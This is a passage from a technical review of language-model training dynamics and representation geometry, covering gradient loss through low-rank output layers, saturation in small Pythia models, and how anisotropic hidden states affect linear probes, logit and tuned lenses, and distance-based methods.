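In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, the lost part of the score gradient has 95–99% of the full gradient's length. The surviving part has about 14–31% of that length, rather than 1–5%, because the two parts are at right angles and their squared lengths add up to the full gradient's squared length. This agrees with the cosines of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi found between the full gradient and the surviving part.

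A randomly chosen subspace of d dimensions would preserve about √(d/V) of the gradient's length. For Pythia-1B, with d = 2,048 and a vocabulary size V of about 50,000, this is about 20%, which is in the middle of the measured range. A better choice of directions could preserve much more, since fewer than 1,000 components capture about 70% of Pythia-1B's score gradient. The columns of W evidently do not align with those components.

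Part of the lost gradient is noise, however. Suppose a token has a true probability of 0.7 and the model predicts 0.7. Its error is still −0.3 when the token occurs and 0.7 when it does not. These errors cancel on average, but each one adds to the length of the gradient. The share of the gradient's length that W removes therefore does not measure how much useful information is lost.

To test how well the surviving signal works, Godey and Artzi also changed the scores along the full gradient, then along the direction that results from updating the hidden states, and compared changes of equal size. The full gradient lowered the loss orders of magnitude more efficiently. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same hidden dimension d and gave nearly identical curves, which suggests that d matters here and total size does not. However, a training step cannot change the scores of a batch freely, so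 no model of this kind could follow the full gradient.

### Learning through a narrower output layer

The most direct test used eight models with about 2 billion parameters and the same six transformer layers, with hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Godey and Artzi limited the rank of each model's output layer to a value r between 32 and 4,096 and trained each model on about 11 billion tokens. The table shows each model's final perplexity on Lambada, the last-word prediction test, and its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests.

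| Output rank r | Lambada perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 406.6 | 42.0% |
| 128 | 73.2 | 46.3% |
| 512 | 43.3 | 49.2% |
| 1,024 | 38.1 | 50.4% |
| 2,048 | 37.6 | 50.5% |
| 4,096 | 37.3 | 50.8% |

The model with the highest rank, r = 4,096, needed only about 700 million tokens to reach the final loss of the model with the lowest rank, r = 32, a 16-fold difference in speed. Most of the improvement came below r = 1,024, close to the threshold in the earlier experiment on frozen models, but Godey and Artzi still saw consistent gaps in validation loss at higher ranks.

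The experiment shows that a low-rank output layer slows training even when the rest of the network is the same. Lost gradients may be the reason, but lowering r also restricts the predictions that the model can express, which could also slow training. The narrow models showed nothing like saturation. With r = 32, Lambada perplexity fell from 594 after 5 billion tokens to 496 and then 407. However, these runs lasted only five or six tokens per parameter, so they can't show what a narrow output layer does after very long training.

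To separate what a model can learn from what it can express, Godey and Artzi created an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A transformer with d = 2 could in principle predict it almost perfectly. They trained transformers with 106 million non-embedding parameters and d = 576 on 41 million tokens, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. The models learned small vocabularies easily. As the vocabulary grew, they became more sensitive to the learning rate, and at the largest sizes no learning rate in the tested range worked. When asked to continue a sequence, those models repeated the symbol a few times at most before producing others.

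A shortage of examples might explain this failure, though limited expressiveness can't. Each sequence was 64 tokens long, so a symbol appeared in about 625 sequences with the smallest vocabulary but only about five with the largest, which may be too few for a model to learn to copy it. Varying d with a fixed vocabulary would test the gradient explanation better, but all the models had the same d.

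### A constant loss and a sudden event

The most important measurement for saturation tracks OLMo-2-1B through training. The share of the gradient that disappears in W rose slightly over the first few billion tokens, then stayed almost constant. It fell a little only in a late stage, when the developers changed the data and lowered the learning rate to zero.

A constant loss of signal can slow learning throughout training, but it cannot by itself determine when a sudden change occurs. To explain late saturation, it would have to interact with something that builds up over time. One possibility is W, whose singular values in the small Pythia models gradually become almost equal before they collapse. OLMo-2-1B also does not saturate, and Godey and Artzi did not follow a model that does.

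Their measurement could also miss a collapse. The share that disappears depends on which d-dimensional subspace the columns of W span, but not on the singular values within it. Those values do affect learning. A gradient step on h changes the scores in proportion to

WWᵀ(p − y)

which multiplies each component of the error by the square of a singular value. If one singular value becomes ten times as large as the others, its direction counts a hundred times as much. Spectral collapse could thus suddenly distort the signal to the lower layers while the measured loss stayed the same.

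The distortion depends on what the dominant direction represents. It could be large if that direction separates frequent from rare tokens, but an offset shared by all the rows would have no effect.

Godey and Artzi tried three simple remedies in preliminary experiments, all of which slowed training. They encouraged the columns of W to stay orthogonal, penalized score changes that departed from the full gradient, and sent errors back through a different matrix.

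### Gradient dissent and rare tokens

Gradients can also lose their effect by cancelling each other. Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish (2024), in *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation*, looked for this in Pythia's checkpoints. They first examined which tokens stop improving, using about 2 million predictions on held-out text from the Pile. They count a model as saturated when its loss no longer improves, which includes plateaus as well as rises in loss.

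Pythia-14M and Pythia-1B both stopped improving on the most frequent tokens after a few thousand steps. Both got worse on the rarest tokens, ending at a loss of about 16, which corresponds to a probability of roughly one in ten million. On the tokens in between, which each appear between once in 4,000 and once in a million tokens of text, Pythia-1B kept improving until the end of training, while Pythia-14M stopped partway through. Saturation is concentrated in these moderately rare tokens, which fits the finding that small models trained from different seeds agree least on rare tokens.

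Mircea and colleagues then split the gradient on the final hidden state into two parts:

∂L/∂h = −(1 − pₜ)wₜ + Σⱼ≠ₜ pⱼwⱼ

A gradient step on the attractive part, which contains wₜ, moves h toward the row of the token that occurred. A step on the repulsive part, the sum over all other tokens, moves h away from their rows. When the small models saturated, the two parts grew very long and pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, while the total gradient did not grow. The researchers call this total dissent. It appeared later in larger models, and not at all in those that did not saturate. They interpret it to mean that the model can't improve in one respect without getting worse in the other.

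An offset in W could produce the same numbers without harming the model. Adding the same vector s to every row adds −(1 − pₜ)s to the attractive part and (1 − pₜ)s to the repulsive part, because the probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − pₜ. These terms cancel. In the three-token example, the parts start with a cosine of about 0.05 and lengths of 0.28 and 0.27. Adding (100, 0) to every row lowers the cosine to −0.99995 and makes both parts about 100 times as long, but the total gradient on h and the model's predictions do not change.

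Total dissent may therefore be another measure of W's common offset, unless one first removes the mean row of W. It would then coincide with spectral collapse because both measure the same change. The hidden states of saturated models also came to lie along the same line as the two parts, which fits the jump in average cosine similarity in the last layer. Mircea and colleagues leave open whether dissent causes saturation. The two parts were also moderately and stably opposed in the larger models, which kept learning.

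### Zero-sum learning

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) later studied conflicts between the gradients of different tokens, rather than parts of one gradient. For *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, they trained OLMo-style models with 14 to 472 million parameters and examined why the loss falls quickly at first and then much more slowly. On logarithmic axes, each loss curve looks like two straight lines that meet at a bend.

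Let Δℓᵢ be the change in the loss on token i between two checkpoints. The paper measures how far these changes cancel as

D = 1 − |Σᵢ Δℓᵢ| / Σᵢ |Δℓᵢ|

If every token improves, D is 0. If improvements on some tokens exactly balance losses on others, D is 1, and the researchers call this zero-sum learning. With M as the average size of the individual changes, the size of the change in the overall loss is

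|ΔL| = M(1 − D)

Around the bend, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The change in overall loss therefore shrank from 0.375 to 0.025, a factor of 15. Smaller individual changes account for a factor of 1.5, and increased cancellation accounts for a factor of 10.

The formula holds by definition, so it describes the slowdown but doesn't explain it. Mircea and colleagues point to conflicting gradients as the cause. The gradients of different tokens increasingly opposed each other as the bend approached, and after the bend, small steps along them predicted the changes in loss well. Some opposition is inevitable as training progresses, because the gradients of all the tokens add up to zero at any minimum of the average loss. But larger models have more weights on which the gradients agree, which may be why they keep improving faster after the bend.

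This slowdown came between steps 4,600 and 6,000 of about 262,000, and it also appears in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, so it isn't late saturation. After the bend, each doubling of training steps lowered the loss by about 0.9% in the 14-million-parameter model and 2.4% in the 472-million-parameter one.

Zero-sum learning also can't explain a rise in average loss by itself. When D reaches 1, the average loss stops changing. For it to rise, the loss increases on some tokens must outweigh the decreases on others, and the theory doesn't explain why they would.

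The smallest model in the paper is a further check on the Pythia result. It trained on about 130 billion tokens, or more than 9,000 per parameter. Its loss fell from about 4.05 at the bend to 3.88 at the end of training, close to the value expected from a steadily falling curve. Like the OLMo-14M model of Kulkarni and colleagues, it did not show the late decline in performance seen in the smallest Pythia models, though its learning rate stayed constant after warmup and its data came from a different source.

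### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly on why the loss rises again and why it does so late. The table shows which observations we would expect from each explanation alone.

| Explanation | Small models level off too high | Loss rises again | Change is late and sudden | OLMo-14M does not decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions to express predictions | Yes | No | No | No |
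| Gradients lost in passing back through W | Yes | No | No | No |
| Conflicts between gradients | Yes | No | Only if the conflict appears suddenly | No |
| Low effective rank of W | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, if the rank drops suddenly | Yes |
| Instability due to design or training settings | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

Low effective rank fits most of the observations in the table, but it conflicts with the OLMo run that had a low rank and no decline. It might be that only a sudden drop in rank is harmful. In that case, how the rank fell would matter more than its final value, and the cause of the sudden drop would still need explaining.

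An instability due to design or settings explains why some small models decline and others of the same size do not. It also fits Elgaar and Amiri's experiments, in which changing only the order of the training samples prevented the late jump in small Pythia models. But an instability alone doesn't explain why larger Pythia models with the same design stay stable. The limits of a small hidden dimension d could explain this difference by leaving small models less able to absorb a disturbance. A small hidden dimension combined with a training instability therefore fits the evidence better than either does alone, though no experiment has yet tested the combination.

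Two experiments would narrow the possible explanations. Training Pythia-14M several times with sequential attention and otherwise identical code would show whether parallel attention matters. Limiting the largest singular value of W during an otherwise unchanged run would show whether spectral collapse contributes to the rise in loss or only accompanies it.

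## Linear probes and other linear readouts

The hidden states of the smallest Pythia models become much more anisotropic when the models saturate. Neither a common offset nor dominant directions reduce what an ideal linear probe can recover, because the probe's weights can compensate for both. But real probes are trained with penalties, for a limited time and on few examples, so the scale of the hidden states affects how much they recover.

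### Why an ideal linear probe ignores anisotropy

A linear probe with K possible answers computes softmax(Bh + c), where B is a matrix of weights with K rows and d columns and c is a list of K intercepts. Suppose a researcher replaces every hidden state h with

h′ = Mh + t

where M is any invertible matrix and t is any vector. Centering and whitening are both changes of this kind, as long as every direction has some variance. Now give the probe the weights B′ = BM⁻¹ and the intercepts c′ = c − BM⁻¹t. Then

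B′h′ + c′ = BM⁻¹(Mh + t) + c − BM⁻¹t = Bh + c

Because M is invertible, probes can make the same predictions from the changed hidden states as from the original ones. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same, and if only one set of predictions achieves it, the best probes in both cases make those predictions.

For example, dividing the long axis of cloud B by 94.9 makes the cloud round, and multiplying the probe's weights on that axis by 94.9 keeps its predictions the same. Subtracting the offset of cloud A changes only the intercepts.

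The proof assumes that the probe has an intercept, that the change is invertible, and that training reaches the best weights without a penalty on their size. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice.

### Penalties and slow training

Researchers usually penalize large weights to prevent overfitting. The effect is easiest to calculate for ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a category. It minimizes the average squared error plus a times the sum of the squared coefficients. Along a principal component with variance v, let s be the covariance between the hidden states and the number to be predicted. The best coefficient is s/v without the penalty and s/(v + a) with it, so ridge regression multiplies the coefficient by

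v / (v + a)

With a = 1, a direction with variance 10,000 keeps 99.99% of its coefficient, while a direction with variance 0.01 keeps only 1%. The penalty nearly removes the second direction even if it predicts the property perfectly. Penalized logistic regression has no formula this simple, but it also favors directions with large variance because it can use them with small weights. A probe with a fixed penalty can therefore lose accuracy from one checkpoint to the next just because the variances have changed.

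Lowering the penalty to a = 0.0001 would let the small direction keep 99% of its coefficient. But every other direction of that size would keep 99% too, including those that contain only noise, so the probe would need more examples to tell them apart.

Gradient descent causes a similar problem even without a penalty. If the loss is half the average squared error, each step multiplies the error in a direction's coefficient by 1 − ηv, where η is the learning rate and v is the variance along that direction. When the largest variance is 10,000, training diverges if η is above 0.0002. A rate of 0.0001 removes the whole error in that direction in one step but is far too low for the other directions.

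| Variance of the direction | Coefficient kept by ridge regression (a = 1) | Steps to halve the error (η = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 |
| 100 | 99% | 69 |
| 1 | 50% | about 6,900 |
| 0.01 | 1% | about 690,000 |

After a few thousand training steps, a linear probe would have learned almost nothing from the direction along which the hidden states are smallest. The loss would have almost stopped falling by then, so a researcher who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the hidden states contain no more information.

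A common offset also slows training. Cloud A has variance 1 in every direction, so after centering, a learning rate of 1 would solve the problem in one step. Without centering, the offset of length 100 acts like a direction with a variance of about 10,000. The learning rate must then be about 0.0001, and at that rate the error in directions at right angles to the offset takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

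The usual precaution is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) calls this essential for its probes, which read 2,048-dimensional hidden states from a vision-language model. Without it, according to the paper, the lengths of the hidden states dominate the optimizer's steps, and probe accuracy reflects their scale more than the information they contain.

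Standardizing corrects outlier dimensions but not correlations. Suppose two coordinates both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98. The variance is then 1.98 along their sum and 0.02 along their difference, a ratio of 99. Standardizing leaves this ratio unchanged because both coordinates already have variance 1. How much standardizing helps therefore depends on whether the large variances belong to single coordinates. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the models it measured, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the total variance on average and the top five held about 19%. That is uneven for a space with thousands of dimensions, but much less extreme than the 90% in cloud B.

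Sometimes standardizing has almost no effect. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports a test on an image model using a reverse probe, which predicts the hidden states from known properties of the image. The probe explained 18.1% of the variance on the raw coordinates and 17.5% on the standardized ones.

### Few examples and principal components

A linear probe with an intercept can fit any labels on up to d + 1 d-dimensional hidden states, provided the states are affinely independent. With a few hundred examples and 2,048 coordinates, many probes therefore have perfect accuracy on the training data. The optimizer or the penalty determines which one training produces, and that choice depends on scale.

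Suppose a linear probe has only two training examples, with hidden states (100, 0.1) and (−100, −0.1) and target values 1 and −1. The small second coordinate carries the signal, and the large first coordinate matches the targets by chance. The smallest coefficients that fit both examples are about 0.01 and 0.00001, so the first coordinate contributes 0.999999 to the prediction for the first example and the second contributes 0.000001. If the coordinates were standardized first, each would contribute half. More examples would show that the first coordinate doesn't predict the target, but with only these two, the probe relies almost entirely on noise because of the raw scale.

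Many researchers deal with the shortage of examples by keeping only the leading principal components. This step is not invertible, so it can permanently discard the signal, depending on the property being probed. Holmström and colleagues found language identity almost entirely outside the leading components in some model families, while a study of refusals found most of the relevant signal inside them.

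In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small instruction-tuned model with d = 2,048, on 784 factual questions. The model refused to answer 147 of them and answered 402 incorrectly, which Kazei calls confabulation. Kazei trained a probe at each layer to predict, from the hidden state just before the answer, whether the model would refuse or confabulate. This involved standardizing the coordinates, keeping 16 principal components and fitting a logistic regression with the default penalty, using the training split for all three steps.

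The probe was most accurate on the last layer, at 89.4% on held-out questions. Always predicting that the answer was wrong would score 73.2%, and a classifier that used only the words of the question scored 82.0%. Using the hidden state therefore added 7.4 percentage points over using the question's words alone.

Kazei then repeated the analysis with 4, 8, 32, 48 and 64 components. For every property tested, the best accuracy varied by at most 5 points. In a separate check, two components predicted refusals with 86.9% accuracy. The choice of 16 therefore did not produce the result. The test is weaker evidence on whether the remaining directions hold further information, because it stops at 64 components and each added component also adds a weight that the probe must fit from a few hundred examples.

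Kazei also tested a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many candidate features. The direction belonged to a feature that was active in every refusal, and pushing the hidden state along it made the model begin its answer with "As", which usually leads into "As of my knowledge cutoff". The closest vector that the 16 components could form had a cosine of 0.37 with this direction, so keeping only those components discarded about 86% of its squared length.

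The direction was clearly informative. The hidden states' projection onto it alone ranked a random refusal above a random wrong answer 89.5% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the probe. Yet adding this projection to the probe did not improve its ranking. The retained components evidently carried the same information, so discarding most of an informative direction did not harm the probe here. A probe's success on a reduced set of components therefore does not show that the reduction kept every relevant direction.

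### The difference of class means

The simplest linear readout skips training altogether. It subtracts the mean hidden state of one class from that of the other and scores each hidden state by its projection on the result:

δ = μ₁ − μ₂

A common offset cancels in the subtraction. Dominant directions do not, because δ takes no account of how much the hidden states vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this with

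w = Σ⁻¹δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states after subtracting each class's own mean.

Suppose the two class means differ by 6 along one axis and by 3 along another, and the variance within each class is 100 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The difference δ = (6, 3) points mostly along the first axis, where the classes overlap heavily. The corrected direction is (0.06, 3), about 62° from δ. If both classes are equally common and normally distributed, projecting onto δ gives 65% accuracy, compared with 94% for the corrected direction.

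In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression finds this same corrected direction given unlimited data and two normally distributed classes with the same covariance. Unlike the plain difference of means, linear discriminant analysis shares the ideal probe's invariance, because an invertible change of the hidden states alters δ and Σ in ways that cancel in the scores.

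The corrected direction separates the classes better, but it is not necessarily the direction along which the model represents the property. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the unrelated feature, while the difference of means still points along the truth direction if the unrelated feature is equally common in both classes. The two methods would agree if the variance within each class were the same in every direction, but they can differ widely in anisotropic hidden states.

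Marks and Tegmark compared the methods on three sizes of LLaMA-2 with simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. In the larger models, the plain difference of means classified statements from other datasets about as accurately as logistic regression. (They used the covariance correction only when the test statements came from the training dataset, since another dataset may have a different covariance.)

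They then added or subtracted each direction from the hidden states to see whether the model would treat false statements as true and true ones as false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal, the direction from logistic regression on city statements scored 0.13 for false statements and 0.19 for true ones in the 13-billion-parameter model. The difference of means scored 0.77 and 0.90. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap was smaller, and each method did better on one type of statement. Logistic regression scored 0.55 for false statements and 0.99 for true ones, and the difference of means scored 0.58 and 0.89.

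Differences in push size may explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, as measured by its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The push along the difference of means, δ, therefore has length |δ|. A push along any other direction has length |δ| times the cosine of its angle to δ, which is less than half of |δ| at 62°.

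Kazei found large differences between directions even when pushing hidden states equally far along each. A push of 0.30 times the average hidden-state length changed the first word to a refusal opening in 35% of held-out wrong answers along the probe's direction, 91% along the autoencoder feature, and 100% along a direction optimized to produce this change. The best direction for reading a property is therefore not always the best one for changing it.

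In Kazei's data, the difference of means was 63° from the probe's direction. It lay almost entirely in the plane of the first two principal components, where the wrong answers varied most. The probe's direction had less than half its length in that plane and was close to the covariance-corrected difference. When Kazei applied the output layer to the probe's direction, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". Applying it to the difference of means gave a mixture of "as" and words such as "current" and "present", which suggests that the difference of means also picked up the topic of the questions.

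Kazei also refitted the probe on the same layer's hidden states before the final RMSNorm. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 88.9%, but the new direction had a cosine of only 0.49 with the old one and less than half its effect on the first word. The invariance proof makes this unsurprising. Rescaled hidden states permit the same predictions through different weights, so equal accuracy does not mean that two probes have found the same direction. (RMSNorm divides each hidden state by its own length, so the proof applies only approximately.)

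A common offset can still mislead someone who interprets the projections. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) computes a language direction δ from 30 pairs of French and English sentences and warns against taking raw projections on it at face value in late layers. The subtraction used to compute δ removes the offset from it, but the hidden states projected on δ still contain the offset. If the offset is m, every projection includes the same extra amount m·δ, so even an English sentence can have a large positive "French" score. Comparing each projection with the average projection avoids the problem.

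Class means also determine whether a linear probe can learn anything from the hidden state. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that if all classes have the same mean, the best linear probe ignores the hidden state and always predicts the class frequencies. To prove this for a softmax probe, suppose B is zero and the intercepts reproduce the class frequencies fₖ. The average gradient on row k of B is then fₖ(μ − μₖ), where μ is the overall mean and μₖ the mean of class k. This is zero when the means are equal, and because the loss is convex, no other weights can do better. Equal means stay equal under any invertible affine map, so centering or whitening cannot help. The hidden states may still contain class information, but only a nonlinear probe could extract it.

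### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Some readouts use the model's own output layer instead of training a new one. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, takes a hidden state from an earlier layer, applies the model's final normalization and multiplies by W. This gives next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped at that layer.

The invariance proof does not protect the logit lens, because W is fixed and cannot adapt to an earlier layer's geometry. If the hidden states of that layer are h = m + r, where m is their common offset, then, leaving the normalization aside, the scores are

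Wh = Wm + Wr

The term Wm favors the same tokens in every context. The final layer also has an offset, so the error comes from the difference between the two offsets.

For example, the three-token model at the start had rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and gave its second token a probability of 0.27. If an earlier layer had the same hidden state plus an offset of (5, 0), the lens would add 5 to the first score and subtract 5 from the third. The second token's probability would fall to 0.0025, although the differences between hidden states in different contexts would not change.

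*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) measured the logit lens's bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. It averaged the logit lens's probabilities over many contexts, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages. The divergence was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

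Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a vector b:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

The vector b can replace the earlier layer's offset with the final layer's. The matrix A can rescale and rotate the remaining directions, which also change between layers. In Pythia-12B, for instance, layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the covariance. Belrose and colleagues train A and b to match the model's final output while keeping the model frozen. A translator has about d² weights, while a new output layer has Vd. When d is 768 and V is 50,000, that is 0.6 million weights instead of 38 million.

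The tuned lens had much lower bias and lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the model families tested. A translator trained on one layer also worked fairly well on nearby layers. Translators lost more performance when moved between layers whose covariance matrices differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between covariance similarity and performance loss.

If we ignore the normalization, the tuned lens is a linear probe with output matrix WA, so in principle it has the same invariance. But Belrose and colleagues trained each translator for only 250 steps, starting from the identity. Under gradient descent, A probably stays close to the identity in directions with little variance.

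Both lenses remain in use, for example in *LLM Microscope* (2025). According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the logit lens is informative in the last third of a network but often produces gibberish in early layers, while the tuned lens shows that factual information often emerges much earlier. Gibberish from the logit lens is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks information. However, the tuned lens may predict the final output at a layer where the model has not yet made its prediction, because the translator can use any information that correlates with that output. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by removing the directions that most influenced the tuned lens, and found that these also tended to strongly influence the model's own output.

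### Does the architecture make information linearly readable?

The output layer is itself a linear readout, which may help to explain why linear probes work so often. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that this follows from the transformer architecture, because attention heads and the output layer read the hidden states through matrices. If a weighted sum of their outputs reveals a feature, such as whether a text is about France, that sum can be written as w·h, where h is the hidden state and w is a fixed vector. The hidden states of two contexts with the same sum can then differ only at right angles to w, so everything relevant to this readout lies along one direction that is the same in every context.

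The algebra is correct, but the theorem assumes most of what it is meant to explain, because it applies to features that a linear readout can already recover and does not determine which features those are. Feed-forward networks and attention weights also use hidden states in nonlinear ways, as Saurez and colleagues partly acknowledge, so a model could store information in a form that only these parts can use.

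In a more informative experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, a solution known from earlier work on transformers with linear output layers, and the linear probe also succeeded in those runs. A nonlinear output layer therefore allows representations that a linear probe cannot read, which supports the idea that a linear output layer discourages them.

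The argument holds for any variance along w. A direction can be perfectly readable in principle even if its variance is 0.01 and other directions have variances of 10,000. The model can learn suitable weights for it from billions of tokens, while a probe may have only a few hundred examples.

Saurez and colleagues also built a classifier that needs no labeled examples. It projects descriptions like "the country of the Eiffel Tower" onto the vector for a class name, such as "France". They first subtract the average of the class vectors to remove what the names have in common. The best attention head in LLaMA3-8B classified 84% of animal descriptions and 83% of country descriptions correctly. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of many heads.

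### Absent or badly scaled

The lenses and probes developed for transformers also work on other designs. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applies both lenses to recurrent models. One of these, Mamba, replaces attention with a recurrent state that it updates at each token, and it provides an extreme example of a common offset.

*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) tested whether a frozen Mamba model with 130 million parameters produces useful summaries of sentences. Wagh and Singh compared the final recurrent state with two summaries of the model's outputs, the mean over all tokens and the output at the end of each 32-token stretch. The average cosine similarity between the final states of different sentences was 0.9999. They trained a probe on these states to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard test set. The probe labeled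 all 1,043 validation sentences grammatical, including the 322 that were not.

Wagh and Singh conclude that the final states are effectively constant, so a probe can't learn anything from them. Their other results do not fit this explanation. The table includes RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size, for comparison. The average cosine and the similarity score both come from a set of sentence pairs with human ratings. The similarity score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the cosines.

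| Sentence summary | Average cosine | Similarity score | CoLA, Matthews correlation | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, end of each stretch | 0.9999 | 0.316 | 0.246 | 80.5% |
| Mamba, mean of outputs | 0.9966 | 0.236 | 0.253 | 84.4% |
| Mamba, final state | 0.9992 | 0.281 | 0.000 | 79.0% |
| RoBERTa, mean of outputs | 0.9839 | 0.650 | 0.475 | 87.7% |

A probe trained on the same kind of final state that failed on CoLA told positive from negative film reviews with 79% accuracy, which it could not have done with a constant input. This result comes from a single training run. The outputs at the end of each stretch also had an average cosine of 0.9999, but they did not fail on CoLA.

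A high average cosine limits how large the differences between hidden states can be relative to their shared offset, but it doesn't limit how much information those differences carry. If each hidden state is the sum of this offset and a remainder that varies between sentences, a cosine of 0.9999 means that the remainder is about 1% as long as the offset. An ideal linear probe would subtract the offset through its intercept and multiply the remainder by 100.

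Wagh and Singh's probe was a small nonlinear network that began with LayerNorm, and they trained it for ten passes over the data. LayerNorm would leave most of the offset in place unless the offset were nearly equal in every coordinate. If the offset stayed, the probe would learn slowly from the small remainder of each state. The sentiment dataset has about eight times as many training sentences as CoLA, so ten passes give the probe about eight times as many updates, which may be why it learned sentiment but not CoLA's grammaticality task. Sentiment may also be easier to read from these states than grammaticality.

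Wagh and Singh tried to reduce the anisotropy by changing how the frozen model updates its state, so that new information would be more nearly orthogonal to the existing state. But the average cosine stayed at 0.9999, and the similarity score fell from 0.316 to 0.259. They left simpler corrections, such as subtracting the mean vector, to future work.

Centering and rescaling the final states would be the most direct test of whether information about grammaticality is absent or badly scaled. If accuracy on CoLA then rises, the states contained the information but the probe could not use it. If accuracy stays at zero, training the probe for longer and on more sentences would show whether the problem is a lack of examples. A failure would start to count as evidence that the states contain nothing about grammaticality only after those checks and a nonlinear probe on the rescaled states. Even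 then, it would apply only to the vectors that Wagh and Singh used, which average the recurrent state over 16 values per channel and may lose information.

Bad scaling can also cause information to be lost when a computer rounds the numbers. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps about eight significant binary digits, so neighboring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If a coordinate has an offset of 1 and varies by 0.01 between sentences, rounding leaves a few distinct values. Rounding is not invertible, so centering the stored hidden states afterwards cannot recover the lost differences.

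## Nonlinear probes, distances and clustering

A linear probe can compensate for anisotropy because it gives each direction its own weight. Nearest-neighbor searches, kernels and most clustering methods instead compare hidden states with a fixed formula, so the directions with the largest values count most. A neural-network probe could also correct for these differences in scale, but only if training finds suitable weights.

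### Distances, kernels and neighbors

Squared Euclidean distance sums the squared differences between the coordinates of two hidden states. A common offset cancels from these differences, but dominant directions still affect the distance, because a direction with standard deviation σ contributes 2σ² on average.

Suppose the hidden states vary along ten directions with a standard deviation of 100. Along an eleventh direction, the means of two classes differ by 2, and the standard deviation within each class is 1. The ten wide directions contribute 10 × 2 × 100², or 200,000, to the mean squared distance between two hidden states. The class gap adds 4 when the two states belong to different classes. The contribution of the wide directions varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 89,000, so a hidden state's nearest neighbors would come from its own class hardly more often than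 chance. A linear probe that uses only the eleventh direction would classify 84% of the hidden states correctly.

More data would not help much. Only neighbors that are very close in all ten wide directions would reveal the class gap, and the chance that two random hidden states are within 1 of each other in all ten is less than one in 10²².

Kernel methods, such as many support vector machines, turn distances into similarities, often with

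k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A common rule sets ℓ² near the typical squared distance. With ℓ² = 200,000, the class gap lowers the similarity by only 0.001%. With ℓ = 1 the gap would matter, but nearly all pairs would have a similarity of practically zero, and the classifier could only memorize its training examples.

Cosine similarity depends on the offset, in a way that the high average cosine does not reveal. Write two hidden states as m + r and m + r′, where m is a long common offset, and let r⊥ and r′⊥ be the parts of the remainders at right angles to m. Then

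cosine ≈ 1 − |r⊥ − r′⊥|² / 2|m|²

All the cosines are close to 1, but pairs with higher cosines still have smaller Euclidean distances between r⊥ and r′⊥. With a large offset, cosine neighbors are therefore nearly the same as Euclidean neighbors.

For example, suppose three hidden states have remainders (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). Without an offset, the first has a cosine of 1 with the second and 0 with the third. Adding a third coordinate of 100 to each changes these cosines to 0.9998 and 0.9999, so the first state's nearest neighbor is now the third. If all the remainders had the same length and were at right angles to m, the offset would not change the order of neighbors. Similar lengths could explain why centering barely changed the token-level neighbor score in the comparison of multilingual models.

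### Four measures of sharing between languages

That comparison, by Holmström and colleagues, is the most detailed test of how anisotropy affects distance and clustering methods in current models. To find out how similarly multilingual models represent different languages, they applied four published measures to the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages.

Neighbor overlap finds the five nearest neighbors of each token by cosine, among 10,000 tokens from each language. It combines the share of tokens that have at least three other languages among those five neighbors with the share of other languages that ever appear near a given language's tokens. The mixture-model score keeps the principal components that cover 98% of the variance, fits one normal distribution per language, and counts how many tokens fit another language's distribution better than their own. The other two measures compare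 sentence averages across translations. CKA, which Diehl Martinez and colleagues used on checkpoints, compares the two sets of averages as wholes. Neuron correlation computes the correlation for each coordinate separately and averages the absolute values.

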